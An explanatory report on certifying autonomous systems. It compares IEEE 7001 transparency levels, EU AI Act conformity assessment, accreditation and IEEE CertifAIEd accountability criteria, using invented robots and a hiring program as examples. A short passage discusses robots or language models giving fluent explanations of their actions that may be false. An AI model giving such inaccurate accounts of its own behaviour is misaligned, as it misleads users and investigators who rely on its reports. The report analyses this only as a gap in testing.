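# Certifying autonomous systems: transparency standards compared with safety certification in aviation and medicine

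## What it means to certify an autonomous system

Certification lets people rely on a product that they cannot check for themselves. A body other than the maker examines the product, or the way the maker works, against a list of requirements and attests to the result. Airliners and heart pacemakers go through procedures like this before they reach users, and engineers and legislators are now writing requirements for autonomous systems too. Many of these new requirements concern transparency. IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, grades how transparent a system is, and the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of riskier systems to keep records. Aviation and medical regulators start from the harm a product could do and ask for evidence that such harm will be rare. Comparing these approaches is difficult because the same word often means one thing in a standard and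 another in a statute.

### What counts as autonomous

IEEE 7001 defines an autonomous system as one that makes decisions itself in response to some input, with more or less human intervention. A delivery robot that carries groceries along a pavement fits this definition. It uses input from cameras and range sensors to decide whether to continue, steer round something or stop, and a remote operator may take over when it gets stuck. A diagnostic program that judges whether a chest X-ray shows signs of a lung tumour also fits, and a radiologist can accept or overrule its judgement. Unlike the robot, which can hurt somebody by moving, the program does harm only through what people do with its answer. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield and colleagues, 2021), which explains the draft standard, deliberately applies the definition this broadly, listing systems from drones and robot toys to chatbots and loan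 recommendation systems.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the AI vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the word much more narrowly. A system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Neither example qualifies. A delivery robot that cannot switch itself from carrying groceries to patrolling at night is "automated" in this vocabulary, however well it navigates the street. EU law is closer to the IEEE's usage. The AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, cover machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy". The broad sense is more practical for certification, since somebody has to answer for the robot's decision to cross a road whether or not it can change its own goals.

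### Standards, laws and certificates

A standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Its drafters reach consensus on it, and a recognised body approves it. *ABC’s of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a water pipe to illustrate two kinds of standard. A performance standard might specify the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it. A design standard might specify the gauge and diameter of the copper, which would rule out a stainless steel pipe that would also work. Standards from ISO, IEC, IEEE and similar bodies are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

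Laws bind everyone they cover, but they often state an aim in general terms and leave the engineering detail to standards. The EU formalises this through "harmonised standards", which European bodies such as CEN and CENELEC adopt at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a product that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the law. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, with updates to October 2026), only one such standard for the AI Act had been published by then, and the rest were still in development. This arrangement gives standards committees a large say in what the law requires in practice. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these committees work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission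 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Showing that a particular robot meets a standard or a law requires a conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". For example, the requirement might be that a delivery robot must stop before touching a person who steps into its path. An assessor tests some robots from the production line, inspects the design, or audits the maker's records. A reviewer considers whether that work was adequate. Somebody then decides whether the evidence demonstrates that the robot meets the requirement, and if it does, a responsible body issues a statement saying so, called an attestation. The body may keep checking at intervals, and can suspend or withdraw its statement. A test report, which only gives results, is therefore different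 from a certificate, which is somebody's claim, based on such results, that the requirements are met.

According to ISO and IEC, the assurance that such statements convey is not in itself a legal guarantee. Each statement also covers only certain objects and characteristics, known as its scope, so a true statement can still badly mislead a reader. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know whether a coffee pot is electrically safe. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element cannot establish that, even if every pot conforms to it. Likewise, certifying a delivery robot's battery does not show that the robot will avoid hitting a pushchair.

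### Who checks the checkers

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a firm's claim to be "certified by ISO" is incorrect. Separate organisations, called certification bodies, issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies assess these certifiers and attest that they are competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. An accreditation body's authority may come from a government, from contracts or only from the market's acceptance of it.

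Since January 2026 the international authority in accreditation has been Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which took over from two older associations, according to BIPM's *Global ACI*. Its existence does not settle who checks the accreditors, though. At the top level, according to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the standard for accreditors, and staff from similar bodies assess one another. This is less circular than it sounds, because the peers have reputations and trade agreements at stake, but it still ultimately rests on professional trust.

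Certifiers can also stay outside this structure, since accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification?* (2021) from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), one of the two bodies that Global ACI replaced. Sources differ on whether an unaccredited certificate counts as certification at all. The forum insisted in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017) that a quality management system counts as certified only if the certifier is accredited. ISO says that a body without accreditation may still be reputable. ISO's position fits the formal definition better, and the forum represented accreditors. Still, a buyer who accepts an unaccredited certificate runs the risk that nobody has checked whether the certifier understands the work.

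Where EU product law requires an independent assessment, the assessor must be a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. A national authority evaluates each body before designating it and monitors it afterwards.

### Product or organisation

Certificates that look alike on a company's website can cover different things. The best-known ones, issued under the standard ISO 9001, cover quality management, which is how a company runs its processes. Auditors compare the company's policies and procedures with the standard and check whether staff follow them. *Expected Outcomes ISO 9001* (2020), from the certification body GlobalSTD, warns customers that such a certificate does not make the company's product certified or superior, and does not guarantee that every item conforms.

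A management-system certificate has some bearing on products. In *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, IAF and ISO tell customers to expect a company that "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". Taken with GlobalSTD's warning, this gives a buyer some reason for confidence in a company's products in general, but little reason for confidence in a particular robot. A well-run company can also build carefully to a poor specification. The distinction between certifying a management system and certifying a product already matters for AI, because the only harmonised standard for the AI Act in October 2026 concerns the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems.

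### The maker's word or somebody else's

ISO and IEC sort assessments by who performs them. The first party is the maker. The second is a purchaser or user, or an organisation acting in the users' interest. A third party is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product. ISO and IEC call a maker's own attestation a declaration and reserve "certification" for a third party's, so "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms. A consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party assessment.

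Europe's CE marking, found on toys, drones and medical devices, is a declaration by the manufacturer that the product met the EU's requirements when it went on the market. According to the European Union's *CE marking* page, no central EU body grants it. For some products, typically riskier ones such as medical devices, the law requires a notified body to assess conformity beforehand, and that body's four-digit number must then appear beside the CE marking. The manufacturer pays for the assessment, so the notified body is independent only in the sense that the manufacturer does not control it.

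Carnahan and Phelps consider a declaration generally suitable where a product that falls short would do little damage, where penalties deter false claims, or where the authorities can get bad products off the market. A declaration might therefore be suitable for a grocery robot that weighs five kilograms and moves at walking pace. It is harder to justify for a program that sets the order in which a doctor looks at X-rays, since a missed tumour may go unnoticed for months and recalling the program would not help the patient.

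Regulators fit this scheme badly. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* lists government as a category separate from the three parties. ISO and IEC instead mention regulators among the organisations that represent users. That would make regulators' work second-party assessment, and the vocabulary has no special term for a second party's attestation. On a literal reading, an aviation authority's certificate would therefore not be certification. More sensibly, common usage treats attestation by any body other than the maker, including a public authority, as certification.

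### Optional or compulsory

Certification can be a voluntary marketing aid or a legal condition of sale. ENERGY STAR, the American label for energy-efficient goods, is voluntary, so a fridge can be sold without it. US rules require independent laboratory tests for children's products, backed by civil and criminal penalties. Approval is also compulsory for aircraft and riskier medical devices.

Mandatory certification is not always independent, and voluntary certification can be. ENERGY STAR is voluntary but relies on independent certifiers, while CE marking is mandatory for the products it covers but may rest on the manufacturer's own assessment. Making certification mandatory mainly changes who chooses the requirements. A company seeking a voluntary certificate can pick the standard and scope that suit it, and can leave a failed attempt undisclosed. The EU also warns about organisations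 that sell "voluntary certificates" with no legal standing for CE marking, some of them without having tested the product.

### Verification and validation

A system can fail to meet its requirements, and the requirements can themselves be wrong. Engineers check for the first problem through verification and for the second through validation. Winfield and colleagues phrase these checks as the questions "is this system right?" and "is this the right system?"

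Suppose the delivery robot's specification requires it to stop for any obstacle taller than 30 centimetres. Testers set out boxes, bins and dummies, and the robot stops every time, so it passes verification, which checks a system against its specification. Then, on a pavement, it runs over the paw of a sleeping dog 20 centimetres high. The robot worked as specified, but the specification was unfit for pavements. Only validation, which compares the system with its intended use, could have revealed this. How much verification and validation evidence a certifier should demand depends on the stakes. Winfield and colleagues contrast a vehicle's autopilot with a program that recommends music, where a fault is unlikely to endanger anyone.

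"Verification" and "validation" also have other meanings in related fields. When ISO and IEC use the terms for assessing claims, verification confirms claims about what has already happened, and validation confirms claims about an intended future use. Machine learning developers use "validation" in yet another sense.

### Machine learning

In conventional software, a programmer writes explicit rules, such as "stop if an obstacle is taller than 30 centimetres", which an inspector can find in the code. Nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for recognising a pedestrian in the rain or a tumour on an X-ray, so developers use machine learning instead. They collect examples, often with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match those answers well enough. ISO's *Machine learning (ML)* gives the example of a model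 that distinguishes cats from dogs. The finished model is a mathematical function that sorts new pictures into the two groups, and its behaviour reflects the training data. A model can also fit its examples too closely, including their noise, and then perform badly on new ones. To detect this problem, known as overfitting, developers hold back a test set that is not used to build the model. The AI Act uses the term "validation data" for a separate set of examples, which developers use to evaluate and tune a model as they build it. A model can perform well on validation data and still be unsuitable for the hospital that buys it.

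The delivery robot probably combines the two methods, with a learned model to recognise people and hand-written code to apply the brakes. A certifier can read the code, but the learned model contains no written rule about pedestrians, so the evidence has to come from the data, how the developers trained the model and how it performs in tests.

### What a certificate entitles its reader to believe

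This robot might arrive with two certificates, one stating that it records its decisions in a form accident investigators can use, and the other that it will very rarely hit anyone. Somebody who reads the first may reasonably believe that people will be able to find out what went wrong after a collision. It is less clear that they have learned anything about how likely a collision is, or that the second certificate would still hold after the maker retrains the robot on new data. We should therefore ask what each scheme's certificate entitles the reader to believe, whether the scheme comes from a standards committee, a legislature or an aviation authority.

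## Transparency as a property that can be tested

IEEE 7001 is a standard for measuring how transparent an autonomous system is. According to IEEE (2022), the association authorised the project in December 2016 and approved the finished text on 8 December 2021. Anyone can download it free through the IEEE GET programme. The roboticist Alan Winfield chaired the working group, and he and twelve others explained the draft in *IEEE P7001*, a paper published in July 2021. The paper cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI included transparency. The guidelines defined it vaguely and in different ways, so an engineer could not have checked a robot against them.

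The paper describes the project as, to its authors' knowledge, the first attempt to write a standard on transparency. The attempt may have been the first, but Danish Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) was published earlier and contained a method for developers to assess their own system's level of transparency or to specify a level in advance.

### What the definitions require

In *IEEE P7001*, transparency means that an autonomous system or its designers pass information to a "stakeholder", anyone with a reason to need it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder".

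If a delivery robot bumped into a pedestrian and its maker published every sensor reading, the data would bear on the cause of the collision but would mean nothing to the pedestrian. The pedestrian could understand a leaflet about the maker's commitment to road safety, but it would not help explain the collision. User manuals and records of design decisions also count towards transparency, because the information can come from the designers. A robot that cannot explain anything about itself can therefore still be transparent to some degree.

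The word "honest" excludes false or deceptive information. Suppose the robot's software crashes at a kerb and its screen shows "Waiting for pedestrians" because the maker thought that message more reassuring than an error code. The message is clear and seems to give a cause, but it is not transparency because it is false. A harder case is a robot with a separate program that composes a plausible explanation after each action, without access to whatever produced the action. Nobody intends to deceive, but the explanation may still be false, and the definition excludes false information regardless of intent. To check honesty, an assessor needs an independent way of finding out why the robot stopped, which is difficult if a learned model made the decision.

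Explainability is the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". It is the part of transparency that does not require expertise. For example, a detailed data log may make a robot transparent to an accident investigator but leave it unexplainable to its owner.

According to IEEE's summary of the published text, the standard covers systems that could cause physical, psychological, societal, economic, environmental or reputational harm, whether they are robots or only software. It also covers the data used to train a learned model, but not the transparency of one system to another. It sets requirements for designers to meet but does not advise them on how to make a system transparent.

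### Five audiences and a scale from 0 to 5

An owner and a repair engineer need different information about the same robot, so the standard grades transparency separately for five audiences. Two are users and the general public, including bystanders. The other three are experts: safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Designers and operators apply the standard but are not among its audiences.

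For each audience the scale runs from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, the most that is achievable. The working group set level 1 at what people could generally expect of a well-designed system at the time, or what a maker could easily add. It deliberately set the higher levels beyond normal practice, in some cases at things that researchers were still working on. *IEEE P7001* gives the levels for users and investigators in an abbreviated version for robots:

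| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A recorder captures the situation around the robot before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log holds time-stamped sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
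| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function explains the robot's previous action in text or speech | The log follows an existing open or industry standard and also holds high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot has a "what would you do if...?" function | The log also holds the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also receive tools for visualising the log |

The user levels are meant to help people predict what a robot will do. At level 4, someone who lives with a care robot could ask it what it would do if they fell over, and use the answer to decide how far to rely on it. A robot can reach one level without meeting those below it. For example, a care robot that answers questions but comes without a manual would reach level 4 and miss level 1. A user score therefore has to list every level the system meets, and a higher number does not always mean more information.

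Each investigator level builds on the one before. Suppose a delivery robot hits a cyclist at a crossing. At level 1, investigators can watch a recording of the approach. At level 2, they can also see that the range sensor detected something eight metres away and that the brakes came on at one metre. The level 3 log shows that the robot decided to keep going, and the level 4 log shows that it did so because it had classified the cyclist as a parked bicycle. Level 5 adds software for examining these records. The model for these requirements is the aircraft flight recorder, although the draft sets out only in very general terms what a robot's recorder must do.

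For the public, level 1 requires the system to identify itself as a machine, following a law that computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed in 2016. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects, because a robot's cameras may record people who never chose to interact with it.

Certifiers start with documents that show how the maker verified and validated the system, including at least a technical specification. At the upper end of the scale, they may receive the source code and everything they need to repeat the tests. If the system learns, that includes details of what the training data contained and where it came from.

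The levels for lawyers and expert witnesses mostly concern the company. Level 1 requires the company to have certified quality management, for instance under ISO 9001. Level 2 requires an ethical risk assessment, a structured search for the harms a system might cause, including psychological and social ones. Level 3 adds established processes of ethical governance, and level 4, the highest in the paper's examples, adds complete audit trails for all of these. A court deciding whether a company was careless would want these records, but they contain little about how a particular robot makes decisions.

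### From the draft to the published standard

The working group kept revising the draft after the paper appeared. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2023) reviewed several IEEE documents as possible material for standards under the AI Act, including a draft of IEEE 7001 from October 2021, two months before approval. That draft divided users into lay users, experts in the field where the system works, and technical experts who diagnose and maintain it. Under this division, a hospital's radiologists and IT staff could have separate manuals.

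The content of the lower user levels had also become more specific. According to the Commission's reviewers, the first two levels covered example scenarios, principles of operation and interactive training materials. Some of the material for expert users had to cover safe operation and supervision, and let them rehearse their interactions with the system. This is an improvement on the paper's version, in which a manual turned into a simulation met level 2 whether or not it helped anybody to practise.

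The published standard also seems to have closed the gap at the top of the user scale. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, which summarises the standard, refers to five levels for every audience, "from minimally acceptable to stringent". It describes the legal audience more broadly than the paper does, as expert advisers in litigation or administrative actions, but the five audiences are otherwise the same.

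### Assessing a toy bear

Engineers can apply the standard to an existing system or to one they have not yet built. A System Transparency Assessment records which levels a system meets and the evidence for each. A System Transparency Specification sets out which levels a future system must meet and why. *IEEE P7001* gives one worked example of each, based on an invented product.

The transparency assessment concerns RoboTED, an internet-connected teddy bear. A chatbot on remote servers conducts its conversations, cameras in its eyes recognise faces, and motors in its arms and legs let it shuffle and crawl. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to the bear or come to believe that it cared about them. It also found that parents might trust the bear too much, hackers might get into it, and somebody might trip over it. The bear had no data recorder, so investigating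 an accident would have been nearly impossible. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added one.

The bear reaches transparency levels 1 and 2 for users. A manual for parents explains the risks of addiction, deception and over-trust, and shows how to guard against hacking and check that personal data has been deleted. Parents and children also have an interactive online guide. The bear reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. Certifiers get level 2 from a certificate under a European safety standard for electric toys and from descriptions of the system and its validation. Investigators get level 2 from the new recorder, and lawyers get level 2 because they can see the risk assessment.

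Without the recorder, the investigators' score would have been 0 and the other scores would not have changed, since each audience is scored independently. The scheme is useful here because the profile would have shown the missing recorder at once, whereas an average would have hidden it.

### Specifying a hospital vacuum cleaner

nextVac is an imaginary company that makes domestic robot vacuum cleaners and wants to sell a new line to hospitals, clinics and care homes. Its staff visit such places, discuss what the cleaners need, and then write a transparency specification before they design the product. They subject the resulting design to an ethical risk assessment and repeat the process until they have a product that is feasible and meets both needs. Their specification asks for more than the bear provides:

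| Audience | RoboTED, as assessed | nextVac, as specified |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

Hospital staff would get a manual and an interactive guide. nextVac rejects levels 3 and 4 for users because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. Visitors could see where the sensors are and read what data the robot stores. Certifiers would receive the usual descriptions and a high-level simulation of the robot. The company considers levels 4 and 5 for investigators unnecessary because the robot does little and does not learn.

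These written reasons for stopping at a certain level are probably the most useful part of the procedure. A hospital can point to the sentence it disagrees with. If nextVac later replaced the navigation software with a learned model, its reason for leaving out level 4 would no longer hold.

However, nobody could then have fully achieved the score of 3 for investigators that the drafters' own example sets for a vacuum cleaner. Level 3 requires a log that follows an existing open or industry standard, and according to the same paper, no such standard existed for robots in general, although there was one for cars. The example specifies only that the log will record high-level decisions, which is half of the requirement.

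Work to fill this gap has continued. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offers a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records a robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which has reached at least the final draft stage, sets out common requirements for recording events in all kinds of AI systems. Either might eventually serve as the standard a maker conforms to at level 3.

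### What "compliant" means

Under the draft's rule, a system complies if it meets at least level 1 for at least one audience. Almost every robot on sale comes with a manual, and a manual that describes how the robot behaves is enough to meet level 1 for users. If each of the five audiences had a single score from 0 to 5, there would be 7,776 possible profiles, and all would comply except the one that scores 0 for every audience.

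nextVac reaches level 1 for lawyers by having ISO 9001 certification, which it held before it started work on the hospital robot. Read literally, the rule would mean that everything a company with this certificate makes complies with the standard, even a robot with no manual, no recorder and no indication that it is a machine. The working group presumably did not intend this.

*IEEE P7001* acknowledges that a bare statement that a system is compliant "would be misleading", and says that compliance should be reported by giving the whole profile. It adds that the minimum might be adequate for some bounded and harmless uses. This is a fair answer for readers who know the reporting rule, but most buyers will not know it, and a marketing department would probably prefer the single word "compliant". It would have been safer to withhold that word until a system had reached some level for every audience.

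A maker can also produce a profile entirely on its own. The IEEE Standards Association says designers and operators will use the standard to assess and improve their systems. A self-assessment of this kind is a declaration rather than a certificate, although IEEE runs a separate certification programme, CertifAIEd, that covers transparency.

### Yes-or-no tests

Transparency can't be measured with a meter as energy consumption can, so the drafters defined each level as a qualitative property and asked only whether it is demonstrably present. For example, two assessors checking whether the same robot's log contains time-stamped sensor data would almost certainly agree.

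Assessors might disagree about which circumstances, and how many, a manual must cover when it sets out how the robot will behave. The European Commission's reviewers found the levels generally well defined, but thought that terms such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" needed more precise definitions for assessments to be objective and uniform. They also thought it unclear how to systematically assess the highest levels, such as explanations in natural language.

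A more basic weakness is that the tests check whether the maker has supplied something, while the definition of transparency requires it to be meaningful to the person who receives it. A manual could meet level 1 even if nine out of ten owners misunderstood it. The paper's levels don't include a trial in which, for example, an assessor gives the manual to twenty owners and asks them to predict what the robot will do in ten situations. Their scores would test the property that the definition describes.

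*IEEE P7001* acknowledges much of this difficulty. Its definitions had to be general enough to cover both a chatbot and a driverless car, yet precise enough for somebody to answer yes or no. It was hard to foresee what people within some audiences would want transparency for, and without a purpose it was hard to decide what to require. The paper therefore treats IEEE 7001 as an "umbrella" standard. Later standards, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, would inherit its general definitions and make them precise for vehicles, healthcare or other fields. This division of labour is sensible, provided that the later standards are written.

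### Levels that nobody could yet reach

Some of the higher levels depended on techniques that were not ready for use in 2021. The paper's examples are the "why" and "what if" functions for users and the more demanding levels of verification for systems that learn. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks, could already explain its actions in 1972. But SHRDLU worked from rules that its programmer had written, so it could look up the reasons it gave. A neural network has millions or billions of parameters and no equivalent list of reasons.

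The European Commission's reviewers considered research on explaining AI decisions to be at an early stage, with few methods mature enough to standardise. According to a draft ISO/IEC document they cited, nobody yet knew whether the explanations from a number of methods reflected how the system had reached its decision. Some methods also gave different explanations for the same case when rerun. ISO/IEC (2025) has since published the document, which catalogues methods and their properties. The reviewers had regarded it as a natural companion to IEEE 7001 because it describes ways of producing explanations, while the IEEE standard describes only the result.

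Since 2021, language models have made it easy to build a robot that gives a fluent answer to "why did you just do that?" An assessor who checked only that this function worked would judge that the robot met level 3. But the standard's definition of transparency excludes false answers, and checking that the answers are true has not become as easy as producing them.

Level 4 for investigators has a similar gap. A log may record that the delivery robot kept going because it had classified the cyclist as a parked bicycle. This gives a reason for the decision but does not explain the classification. The abbreviated definition does not specify how far back the reasons must go, so a maker could plausibly claim level 4 with a log that does not explain the learned model's outputs.

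*IEEE P7001* asks whether a neural network is transparent if an engineer can inspect every part of it and still not understand how it behaves as a whole, and leaves the question open. It also reports disagreement over whether a plain log is better than an explanation, because any explanation interprets events and can introduce errors. The definition seems to settle the first question, since information that its recipient cannot understand is not in a meaningful form. It helps less with the second, because a log that is useless to everybody else may be meaningful to an investigator with software and six months to study it.

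The working group gives two reasons for including levels that systems cannot yet reach. First, it wanted the standard to push designers beyond existing practice, and it expected the science to advance within the standard's lifetime. Second, it considers assessment worthwhile even when a system falls short, especially one that learns, because a low score exposes the gap. The second argument seems stronger, since a hospital that knows its diagnostic program scores 0 on explaining itself can plan around that. The first works only if makers want high scores, and the standard gives them no reason to.

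The reviewers preferred simpler means for the makers of high-risk systems under the AI Act, such as documentation, well-designed screens and well-calibrated measures of confidence. A well-calibrated program that reports 90 per cent certainty is right about nine times in ten. None of these means explains why a program reached a particular answer, but they are easier to verify than a generated explanation, and a radiologist deciding whether to overrule a program might find an accurate confidence figure more useful.

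### Privacy and security

Information that helps an investigator or a user may compromise someone else's privacy. In an example from *IEEE P7001*, some of a toy bear's explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. Transparency can also conflict with security, because keeping a system's workings secret is often the first line of defence against attackers.

The nextVac specification contains two requirements that are hard to reconcile. It requires level 3 for investigators, and it requires that the log contain no personal data. The investigator levels are cumulative, so level 3 includes the level 1 requirement to record the situation around the robot, which on a hospital ward consists largely of patients. nextVac could perhaps use range sensors instead of cameras and accept a less informative recording, but the example does not explain how the company would meet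 both requirements.

The proposal is to let an ethical risk assessment determine how much transparency is appropriate, and to tie transparency assessments closely to established standards for information security. A maker can be open about how it protects data without disclosing the data. In one scenario from the draft, someone checks that a program supporting medical decisions keeps patients' records encrypted and lets only a limited list of providers see them. This approach deals reasonably well with privacy but is less convincing for security, because a description of the defences may help an attacker. The standard offers no rule for deciding which should give way when transparency and security conflict.

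### No required level for a given risk

*IEEE P7001* does not specify how transparent a particular kind of system has to be. The same scale applies to a surgical robot and a robot lawnmower, and the maker of either can stop at level 1. The standard states only that safety-critical systems would generally need higher levels, and that makers should choose levels based on an ethical risk assessment, for which it recommends the British standard BS 8611. Makers therefore carry out the assessment that determines how much to spend on transparency, even though they have a financial interest in spending less.

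A general standard could hardly set a sensible minimum level of transparency for every use, because what counts as enough depends on the use, and this one had to cover both loan software and drones. The levels can still become binding if somebody else adopts them, since a contract can make a standard a commercial necessity, as Winfield and Studley point out in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023). A hospital could copy nextVac's profile into its purchasing requirements and refuse any robot cleaner that fell short, and a regulator could do the same for a whole class of products.

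As written, the standard lets a reader check how much information each audience gets. It does not establish that this amount is enough, and it sets no limit on how often a system may fail. Explanations may also make people trust a system more than they should, a risk the drafters list among their unresolved difficulties.

### Use of the standard up to 2026

*IEEE P7001* names two indicators of success: application to real systems and the development of versions for particular fields. By December 2026 there appeared to be no published assessment of a real product and no version for a particular field, such as a 7001.1 for vehicles or healthcare. In December 2025 IEEE still listed the 2021 text as active and had no current projects under the working group's name. Under IEEE's rules a standard becomes inactive if it is not revised within ten years, so the working group or a successor has until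 about the end of 2031 to revise it.

Researchers still cite the standard. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes its audiences and its two procedures, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety and trust in robots, lists it in its references. These citations show that people know of the standard, but not that anyone has used it to assess a machine. Companies may be using it privately, since a company that wrote a transparency specification for a new robot would have no obligation to publish it and might not want competitors to read it.

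The European Commission's reviewers scored the October 2021 draft of IEEE 7001 against the proposed AI Act. For each requirement, pairs of experts agreed on a figure between 0 and 1 for how broadly and deeply the draft covered it. The draft received 0.75 for record-keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency towards users. According to the reviewers, the transparency score was low because the proposed Act required specific items in a system's instructions for use, whereas IEEE 7001 is mostly about explaining behaviour.

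They warned readers not to rely on the scores alone, and recommended that European committees consider adopting parts of IEEE 7001, particularly its guidance on recording a system's decisions, intermediate states and internal events. They had found little else in existing standards that dealt with record-keeping for AI specifically. As of October 2026, quality management is still the only subject covered by a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so nothing borrowed from IEEE 7001 has legal force yet.

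## Accountability as a duty to keep records and name who answers

An assessment under IEEE 7001 can establish that people will learn why a system did something, but not who must respond if they object to the reason. Suppose a supermarket chain uses a program to rank 400 job applications, and the program puts one woman 340th because she spent four years caring for her father. The program is transparent, since its screen correctly shows that she lost most of her points because of the gap in her employment. She asks for her application to be reconsidered, but nobody is required to do so. The recruiter says that the program sets the order, head office says that the supplier chose the factors, and the supplier says that its customers decide whom to interview.

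Accountability means that an identified person or organisation must answer for what a system does, with records that let others check the answer. This hiring system lacks it. A system could also fail in the opposite way, with a named director who must answer for every rejection but cannot find out how the program ranked anyone. The director could apologise to the rejected woman and offer her an interview, but could not tell her whether the program had treated other carers the same way. Accountability therefore needs some transparency to work.

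It also needs planning, because people rarely keep the right records by accident. Naja and colleagues distinguish between an "accountability plan", which lists the information staff should record at each stage of a system's life, and an "accountability trace", the record they actually make. A trace might show who approved a design specification. If the supplier had planned to record who approved the penalty for employment gaps, the woman's complaint could have gone to that person.

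Legal liability is narrower. It means the law can make somebody pay compensation or face a penalty, which usually requires a claimant and a legal ground. If marking applicants down for career gaps were lawful, nobody would be liable, but the chain could still owe the woman an answer. Liability can also exist without much accountability, as when an insurer pays for the damage and the company never finds out what went wrong.

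### An ethics mark for a product

IEEE CertifAIEd is a voluntary programme that certifies products, services and systems against ethical criteria. According to IEEE, it has separate criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and an assessment may use any or all of these sets. Hiring software could therefore be certified without anyone having examined its accountability, so a buyer has to ask which sets the assessor applied.

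IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* (2022) states that its criteria are not an IEEE standard and that it is not a consensus document. It publishes only the upper of two levels of criteria, so outsiders cannot see everything an assessor checks.

The published level has eight goals. Five concern things that promote accountability: governance, clearly specified operation, human oversight, the user's ability to understand and challenge decisions, and upkeep of the system's "ethical profile". The other three concern threats to accountability: errors, missing records and "rubber stamping", where a company does the minimum needed to look compliant. Each goal comes with a list of evidence. The supplier of the hiring program would need an organisation chart showing who is responsible for what, including along the supply chain. It would also need management's approval of the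 program's intended use and risks, a procedure for human intervention, and logs of who did what with the system, how and when. According to IEEE, systems used for decisions about staff need human review throughout their life, while a chip in a fire alarm needs it only during design and manufacture.

These demands are sensible, but they leave two gaps in the woman's case. First, the specification allows *users* to challenge a decision, but it is unclear whether an applicant who never operates the program counts as one. Second, it divides responsibility poorly. It assigns seven of the eight goals to all five groups of duty holders (developers, integrators, operators, maintainers and regulators), so the supplier and the supermarket would both be responsible for nearly everything. This is roughly how the woman's complaint got lost. The organisation chart would have to specify who is responsible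 for what, because the criteria do not.

The remedy for rubber stamping is also mostly more paperwork, such as annual reports and minutes of board meetings on ethics. Questionnaires from business partners and other outsiders are more useful, because a company cannot write those itself.

IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency* requires some evidence that relates more directly to the product. The developer must publish a summary of the design and log the system's behaviour for every input. The developer must also report the accuracy of the system and its parts, although the published criteria set no minimum accuracy.

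### How an assessor grades the evidence

Under the procedure in IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification*, the company and an authorised assessor agree on the scope, then draw up a profile of the product's ethical risks and benefits, which determines the criteria. The company collects evidence, and the assessor explains the requirements and comments on what the company submits. The company then writes a "Case for Ethics", which argues criterion by criterion that the product conforms. A separate certifier reviews the case, writes a report and grants the mark. This separate review matters because the assessor has by then spent weeks or months helping the company to pass.

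The assessor checks for critical findings against the mandatory requirements and gives an overall score from 1 to 5, which aggregates the results for more detailed goals. A score of 3, "meets baseline requirements", is normally a pass, although elements that carry a strong risk may need a higher score. A score of 4 means that the product "sustains" those requirements, but the specification does not explain how sustaining them differs from meeting them. Two assessors are therefore more likely to disagree over whether a product earns a 3 or a 4 than over the yes-or-no tests in IEEE 7001.

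The number of requirements a product must meet depends on whether the assessor rates its impact as low, medium or high, and high-impact products must meet all of them. The published accountability table labels all eight goals "high impact", so read literally it sets none for a low-impact product, though the unpublished criteria may. This should not affect the hiring program, because the high-impact class includes anything likely to harm people's welfare or privacy.

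Slides from Digital Austria (2022) describe a certification in Vienna that used 43 criteria for accountability, from error analysis to the avoidance of "inaction, delay and indifference". The Case for Ethics ran to about 150 pages. Its evidence, much of which could help an investigator, included system architecture, data analyses, role definitions, screenshots and minutes of meetings.

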